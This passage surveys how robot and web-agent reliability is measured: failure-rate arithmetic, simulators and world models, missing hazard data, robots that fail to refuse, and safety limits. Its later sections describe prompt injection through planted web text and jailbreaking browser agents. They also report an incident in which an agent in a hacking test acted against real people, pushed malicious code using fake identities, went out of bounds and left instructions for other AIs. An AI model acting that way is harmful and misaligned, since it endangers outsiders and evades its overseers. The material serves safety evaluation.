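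The same reasoning applies to unfamiliar objects. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, the relevant number is how many different objects the researchers tried, regardless of how often they tried each one. If the 200 vacuums were all the same model, the run provides little evidence about other vacuums.

### The 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns driverless cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives

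$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so estimating their rate with the same precision would take about 125 million miles. Safer cars would need more miles, because their deaths and injuries would be rarer.

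A larger fleet can cover the required miles sooner. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months. But that many cars would be on public roads before anyone had shown that they were safe. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), early release could save more lives overall because the cars would improve sooner, but a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

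The calculation also works with time instead of miles. Suppose a regulator wanted evidence that a home robot seriously injures someone less than once per 1,000 years of operation. That would take 3,000 robot-years without a serious injury. A hundred robots working around the clock would need 30 years. The roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would need about ten weeks if they all worked in homes and also ran around the clock.

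For minor failures, robots already at work provide plenty of trials. At seven seconds per package, one of Ambi's sorting machines handles 3,000 packages in about six hours. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain report that commercial warehouse robots are over 99% reliable at picking and unloading items, and possibly 99.9%.

### Comparing models with fewer trials

Developers often need to know only which of two models is better, but even that can take more trials than researchers run. *Physical AI* warns that scores of 60% and 70% over 20 trials each may differ by chance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs of trials, in which both models start from the same arrangement of objects.

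Researchers can run fewer trials by checking the evidence as it comes in and stopping once it is strong enough, using a test that allows for repeated checks. They can also score how much of the task the robot completed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines the two methods. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, scoring progress this way can reduce the number of trials by about 45%, and in one case 18 trials showed a difference that would otherwise have taken 80.

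The Toyota study compared its models carefully, using 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in a simulator. Each combination of task, model and conditions got 50 real or 200 simulated trials. The people running the real trials didn't know which model they were testing. They tried the models in random order from each starting arrangement, so a change in lighting during the day would affect all the models about equally. They restored the arrangement by matching the camera view to a stored picture.

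The team tried to choose tasks on which the robots would succeed about half the time, because that makes differences between models easiest to see. Such a study can show that pretraining helps, but not that failures are rare. People can also misjudge whether a trial succeeded. When other staff reviewed about a quarter of the real trials, they found a 2.3% discrepancy in the recorded successes, and errors of that size would hide a failure rate of 0.1%.

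Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, shared the work among seven universities that own the same type of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene, writes an instruction and runs two unidentified models one after the other. The evaluator then scores their progress and says which did better. A statistical model turns these preferences into a ranking. In its simplest form, the probability that model A beats model B is

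$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a model's estimated ability. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of the task, since the scenes differ so much. Their 612 comparisons ranked seven models more accurately than conventional testing at one site did. As a reference, they used a ranking based on trials of every model on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts.

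Shared testing covers far more kitchens and tabletops than one laboratory could, but it depends on evaluators finishing their assigned comparisons. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered as evaluators often didn't. This would distort the ranking if they tended to abandon comparisons that their own models were losing.

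None of these methods helps much once both models are reliable. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.1%, both will succeed in about 99 of every 100 comparisons. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one, you need about 4,700 trials of each model.

### Simulated test grounds

A simulator can run those 4,700 trials without wearing out a robot, but its results have to match reality. Toyota tested three tasks in simulation and on real robots, and the real robots did better on two of them. The simulated robots probably did worse at turning a mug upright because the simulator stopped attempts too early. The team had no explanation for the gap on the other task, placing a kiwi in the middle of a table. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even small differences between a simulator and reality can make rising simulator scores an unreliable sign of real improvement.

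World models can produce test scenes that would take a long time to build in a conventional simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted its video generator Veo to predict what a robot's four cameras would see after each movement. The robot model reacts to the predicted images, the generator predicts the next ones, and a person judges the eight-second video they form. The team tested eight versions of a robot model this way and compared the results with those of more than 1,600 real trials.

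Several later systems work similarly. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compare their predictions with real robots, while *DreamTrue* (2026) and *PrimeSim* (2026) use a conventional simulator as the reference.

| Source | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Veo evaluation | Real robots | Ranked eight models accurately, but predicted success rates that were too low |
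| *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* | Real robots | Strong correlation on four tasks, with scores slightly too high |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | Correlation of 0.983 across six models |
| *DreamTrue* | Simulator | Rank correlation of 0.937, with an average error of 7.1 points |
| *PrimeSim* | Simulator | Ranked eight models perfectly, with an average error of 2.8 points |

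The test that produced the 0.983 was easier than it seems. The world model received the movements each robot had made in the real trial, so the robots never had to react to its predictions.

These results support using world models to choose between robot models. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between predicted and real success rates as its main measure of a good test ground. But a high correlation doesn't mean a world model can measure rare failures. The robot models in *PrimeSim* failed between 15% and 71% of the time, and an average error of 2.8 points is nearly three times the failure rate of a robot that succeeds 99% of the time.

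*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models predict how robots fail. The best one correlated with the reference simulator at 0.60 on success rates, but at only 0.05 on the stage of the task at which different robot models failed. Two runs of the reference simulator correlated with each other at 0.94 and 0.90 on the same measures.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that made a robot much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the robot's success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such changes, 95% of the predictions understated the effect, so a developer who relied on them would think the robot much more robust than it was.

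A likely reason is that world models are trained on few failures. *GroundedDream* (2026) notes that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can predict overly good outcomes when a robot departs from them. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* sometimes showed a robot completing a task even though its grasp had failed. The robotics company 1X found that its world model's evaluations of robots became more accurate as it trained on more recordings of the robots' own attempts. Such recordings contain few examples of rare failures, so a shortage of training data also makes the tests less reliable.

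Developers can use real trials to correct a simulator's errors. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. A simple version of this idea estimates the real success rate as

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-s_i)$$

The first term is the average result of $N$ simulated trials. The second term, the correction, is the average difference between real results $y_i$ and simulated results $s_i$ in $n$ scenes that the developer tried both ways. Combining them can give a more precise estimate of an ordinary success rate, but the rule of three still applies to the correction. If simulated and real results match in all 50 paired trials, the simulator could still be missing failures in up to 5.8% of cases.

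Simulators are more useful for finding dangerous failures than for counting them. The Google DeepMind team used edited pictures to put hazards into its test scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying on the keyboard. The team then reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. One such confirmation shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. The simulator also made mistakes when the robot touched small objects, and once made a new object appear from nowhere, so a simulated test with no failures is much weaker evidence than a failure confirmed on a real robot.

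### When the same simulator trains and tests the robot

A robot trained in a simulator can learn the simulator's errors, and a test in the same simulator won't reveal them. Suppose a robot learned to hold a glass with 4 newtons because its simulator assumed a dry surface. It could pass 10,000 tests there, and the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.03%, but it would still drop the glass whenever it was wet. More trials in the simulator reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't correct a wrong coefficient of friction.

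Errors in a world model matter most after reinforcement learning, which can teach a robot to exploit them. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will rise when the gripper narrowly misses it, training in that model can reward near misses, and a test in the same model would count them as successful grasps. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing world models for errors that a robot could exploit, such as false contacts.

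In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) took a published world model of a four-legged robot, trained controllers inside different versions of it, and tested them in a separate physics simulator he had built. Controllers trained in the original world model could walk. Singh then trained 18 copies of the model further on data from his simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's movements more accurately over one and eight steps, yet 13 of them produced controllers that failed, so checking the world model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The audit covered one robot walking on flat ground, and Singh didn't test the controllers on a physical robot.

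Some overlap between training and test conditions is common even in careful work. Toyota's training data included 45 hours of demonstrations from the simulator it used for testing, partly so that robots trained mostly on real recordings could cope with simulated images. The simulated tests used new arrangements of objects, but they still partly measured skill at working in that simulator. The real trials provided a check that didn't depend on the simulator.

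Web agents can complete far more trials than robots. CUA-Master's virtual machines could run 3,000 attempts in about 12 minutes. But these trials can also miss the conditions that cause failures. An agent that pays twice when a page loads slowly could pass all 3,000 if the copied websites never load slowly.

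## Hazards missing from training data and from safety tests

Dangerous situations, like slow-loading web pages, are often missing from both training data and tests. People who record demonstrations try to avoid accidents. Anyone filming chores would put down the pan if a child reached for the stove, so recordings seldom show what a robot should do then. Filters that keep only clean demonstrations then discard some of the few examples that exist.

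Suppose a child reaches into the workspace once per 1,000 hours of recording. A collection of 20,000 hours, about the size of all public robot recordings, would contain about 20 such moments. If each lasts 20 seconds, together they make up one part in 180,000 of the data, so a model could handle every one of them badly and its average prediction error would hardly change. Developers usually measure that error on recordings held back from the same collection. If a hazard occurs $\lambda$ times an hour on average, the chance that $h$ held-back hours contain no example of it is

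$$P(\text{none})=e^{-\lambda h}$$

For 200 held-back hours, that is 82%. The test set would probably not contain a single child.

Training data for web agents has similar gaps. Fara-7B's training examples, for instance, stop before payment. A page written to trick an agent would appear in such data only by accident.

### Robots that repeat memorised movements

Many published success rates for robot models come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Its test tasks differ from its training tasks only in tiny changes to where the objects start. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

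Models that scored above 90% on the original tasks often scored zero when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. One exception was $\pi_{0.5}$, which had more varied training data and still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks after the objects were moved. A robot that reaches for a remembered position is dangerous because it may reach there even if somebody's hand is in the way.

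Newer models do better on some of these tests. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven conditions separately. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used model, succeeded 93.3% of the time with a new background but only 31.9% when the robot's arm started in a different position. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 96.2% with changed starting positions and averaged 87.8% over all the altered conditions, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. It achieved these scores without the large-scale robot pretraining that several of its competitors had, so better training methods can make up for some missing data.

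Harsher tests still cause large drops in success rates. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed movements and faulty position sensors. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage. Adding a distracting instruction reduced two models' success rates almost to zero, though most of the others kept over 60% of their original rate.

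Most of these failures probably come from too little variety in the training data, and recordings of more objects in more places should reduce them. Preserving what the model learned from the web also helps. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), ordinary behaviour cloning gave 61.0% success on LIBERO-PRO. Success rose to 71.9% when training also kept the model's internal representations close to those of the original vision-language model and linked movements to words describing their direction.

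### What safe demonstrations don't teach

A robot can respond correctly to every change in a scene and still perform a task it should refuse. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. As models trained only on the safe tasks got better at them, they also got better at the dangerous ones.

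The same thing happened on a real robot arm. After training only on safe demonstrations, $\pi_0$ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. In a handover task that used a soft mannequin in place of a baby, it completed the safe version 89% of the time and the dangerous version 82%. None of its training demonstrations had shown when it should not hand something over.

This is a clear case of missing data, and the missing examples were easy to make. HazardArena used software to generate trajectories in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the work area and returns to its resting position. Mixing these with an equal number of safe demonstrations cut hazardous completions on the real arm from 39.6% to 0.4%, without reducing success on the safe tasks. The lower figure reflects two failures in 500 trials, so the true rate could be about 1.3%. In simulation,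 the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of tasks that looked alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The robot had partly learned which scenes to avoid by their appearance, so it could still complete a dangerous task involving a new kind of hazard.

Action training may also weaken the judgement a model inherits. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave robots ordinary kitchen tasks with a harmful reason attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed about 95% of these, almost the same share as with harmless reasons. OpenVLA-OFT completed none, but it also failed whenever the reason was harmless, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence.

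Karne and Balaji then trained a simple classifier to detect harmful intent from the models' internal activity. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored almost 1 for the original language and vision-language models. When the harm was only implied, the score was 0.27 lower for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 lower for $\pi_{0.5}$ than for the vision-language models they came from. Robot training apparently made the information harder to read but may not have destroyed it, since a more complex classifier might still find it. A classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the original one, so part of the original score came from particular words.

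### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

General-purpose models that steer robots without action training also often fail to refuse dangerous instructions, which suggests that action training is not the main problem. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in 91 simulated household scenes where the only safe choice was to refuse. When asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of attempts when they controlled the robot.

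In one scene, a cat sat in the path of a microwave door that the robot was told to close. When asked, GPT-6 Astra said that closing the door would be risky, but when it controlled the robot, it planned to keep clear of the cat, then closed the door and hit the cat. Across all the models, about half of the harmful attempts didn't mention the hazard or the victim. The models did worst when only the picture showed the danger.

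The test may exaggerate the problem. Chang and colleagues used a low reasoning setting and didn't mention safety in the prompt. The models may also have treated the scenes as pretend, since they often called the baby a doll until the prompt stated that everything was real. Still, training on more pictures of cats near microwaves would probably not help much, because the models could already recognize the danger but needed to check for it before acting.

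Training examples in which the model has to act on its judgement could help. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares answering a question about an image with pointing to something in it, which resembles a robot or web agent choosing where to reach or click. Fine-tuning on refusals in both forms made models safer in both, and they wrongly refused at most 5.3% of similar harmless requests. Safety training in conversation alone therefore leaves a gap, which developers can fill by also training models on when to refuse to point.

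Models also have weaknesses in recognizing hazards. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which uses scenarios based on American hospital injury reports. In September 2025, the best models identified the type of risk in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but did worse on video, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. In another test, a model received a description of a robot's limits, such as the most it could lift, and had to point to objects the robot could handle safely. Even the best model broke the stated limits in 38.6% of cases. Errors were most common for the shape and type of the gripper, which suggests a shortage of training data about robot bodies.

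*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's July 2026 reasoning model is much better than earlier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people.

More capable robots also create hazards that nobody thought to test. Generalist found that GEN-1 sometimes improvised, for example by shaking a bag to settle its contents or reaching for a falling object. The company calls such behaviour a strength but "at times a liability", because what counts as success depends on the user. Shaking a bag is helpful when it holds clothes but not when it holds wine glasses. More recordings can show what people usually do with bags, but not what a particular customer would want when nobody has said.

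### Harmful requests and hidden instructions on the web

A web agent can cause harm because its user asks it to, for instance by asking for help with a scam. It can also cause harm by following instructions that someone has placed on a web page for it to read, which is called prompt injection. For example, someone could write a product review that includes an instruction for any AI reading it to send the user's address to a third party.

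As with robots, a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may comply when it controls a browser. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 100 harmful browser tasks. After people reworded the requests, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of them and one based on o1-preview attempted 63. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) planted an attacker's instructions in copies of a forum and a code-hosting site. Agents started to follow them in 16 to 86% of cases, depending on the model and its defences, but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%.

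These models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The gap between attacks started and attacks finished is more informative, because it means the agents' lack of skill was protecting users. An agent that improved as much as CUA-Master did on long desktop tasks would finish many more of the attacks it started, unless its developers also taught it to ignore them.

Evaluators mostly run such tests on copied sites, since they can't plant malicious text on somebody else's website or let an agent complete a real fraud. No published study seems to compare how often the same agent causes harm on copied and live sites. A copy probably makes an agent look safer than it is, because it contains only the attacks its designers thought of. But it could also make the agent look more dangerous, if the agent recognises the copy as a test and treats the victims as fictional.

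More data would reduce accidental failures, such as those caused by spilled water, more reliably than failures caused by deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for whatever the training left out.

### The July 2026 test

Testing on the live internet avoids the limits of copies but exposes real people to the agent's mistakes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated computer networks. It let them access the internet to download tools and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

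Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. It also left instructions for other AI systems to read and follow, so web agents may come across hidden instructions written by other agents.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It discovered the problem when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it stopped all the runs within an hour. The activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been monitoring the agents' behaviour in real time.

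A shortage of examples doesn't explain this behaviour well. The agents were trying to complete a difficult task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete as intended. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

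AISI could not be certain when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real, and found mixed evidence on how far the model believed it was in a fictional test. AISI had also seen only a few such events, under unusual conditions, so it could not say how likely they would be outside testing.

A test can also give an agent access to the live internet by accident. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's hacking tests that it was in an offline simulation, although a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent that believes its surroundings are fictional may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so evaluators need barriers that work whatever the agent believes.

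### Staged and generated hazards

Developers can stage some of the situations that demonstrators avoid. The HazardArena trials used harmless stand-ins for dangerous objects and victims, kept the robot inside a marked area and had an operator ready to press an emergency stop. The fall from 39.6% to 0.4% is good evidence that staging works for hazards someone has identified. Staging is less suitable for events that depend on how people move, because a mannequin can't reproduce sudden movements such as reaching for the stove.

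Generated scenarios can cover many more situations. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues used an AI model to turn injury reports into scenarios and, for some tests, into prompts for generating images and videos. People then answered safety questions about each case, and the team dropped the cases on which their answers disagreed. The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images. The team also trained models to reason about a robot's limits before answering, and these models did better than all the leading models of the time.

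The hospital reports give the scenarios a realistic range of injuries, but they describe accidents involving people. A robot may cause different ones, for example by continuing to squeeze someone's hand after they cry out, when a person would have let go. A good score also shows only that a model recognises danger, and the microwave example shows that this is not enough. Tests in generated video, such as those in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, can also show how the robot would move.

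### Rules and limits outside the model

A separate model can check each instruction before the robot acts. In HazardArena, such a judge caught 77% of hazardous tasks and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the threats to property. If one instruction in 1,000 were hazardous, the judge would raise about 130 false alarms for every hazard it caught, and an owner might well switch it off. The false-alarm rate should be lower in an ordinary home, because HazardArena's safe tasks were designed to resemble its dangerous ones. Karne and Balaji found that filters that read only the text of an instruction caught nearly all bluntly harmful requests but very few in which the harm was implied, although people recognised most of those.

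Developers can also give a model written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes generating such rules and amending them with software. This brought models' answers closer to human judgements on the first ASIMOV benchmark. Google's newer ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), tests whether a supervising model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

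Physical limits don't rely on a model's judgement. A cap on a robot's force protects a person's hand even if the robot mistakes the hand for a cup. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) similarly describes separate low-level systems that prevent collisions. But a force limit doesn't stop a robot from gently placing medicine within a child's reach. In the household tests by Chang and colleagues, poisoning tasks of this kind ended in a hazardous situation 61.1% of the time.

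Even stopping safely takes some skill. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robot models trained not to perform a particular task. Some never switched on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but did so in nearly every trial when they took over from another model partway through. Others stopped but dropped the bottle they were holding. Training on existing demonstrations, relabelled so that the correct response at every moment was to stay still and keep the gripper as it was, cut completion of forbidden tasks after a takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no dropped objects. The study used only tasks in which holding still was safe, which it would not be if, for example, the robot were holding a towel over a flame.

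Google's model can stop a humanoid robot when someone comes near and restart it once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory can add a fence or a certified sensor that cuts the power, but a home robot has to work around people, and cutting its power could make it drop a pan or fall on someone.

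For web agents, the equivalent limits are spending caps and restrictions on which sites they can reach. AISI is adding detailed network controls to its hacking exercises, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Such controls would have prevented most of the July actions without any change to the models, but a shopping agent needs access to real shops.

### Gradual deployment and incident reports

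Some hazards will appear only in use, so developers can start with a few robots in restricted settings and expand as evidence accumulates. The case for this approach is less direct than the case for staged hazards, because nobody can release the same robot twice, once quickly and once slowly, and compare the results. The approach also depends on whether serious incidents are rare enough to tolerate in the early stages and whether developers find out about them.

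Injury reports can reveal hazards that a test designer would be unlikely to imagine. The American system behind ASIMOV-2.0 collects about 500,000 of them a year from roughly 100 hospitals, including one about a three-year-old who had taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case. AISI's report had a more immediate effect. The institute changed its own controls, began checking past tests for similar behaviour and published the details so that other evaluators could do the same.

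Jindal and colleagues argue against relying on accidents caused by AI for safety data, because reports of them are scarce and the harm to people is high. Reports of near misses would provide more data with less harm. In simulation, $\pi_0$ completed 33% of HazardArena's dangerous tasks and at least came close to completing 61%, so counting only completed harm would have missed almost half of the dangerous attempts. A home robot's owner may never notice that its gripper stopped a few centimetres from a socket, so the robot would have to record such events itself, and the owner would have to agree to share recordings from inside the home.
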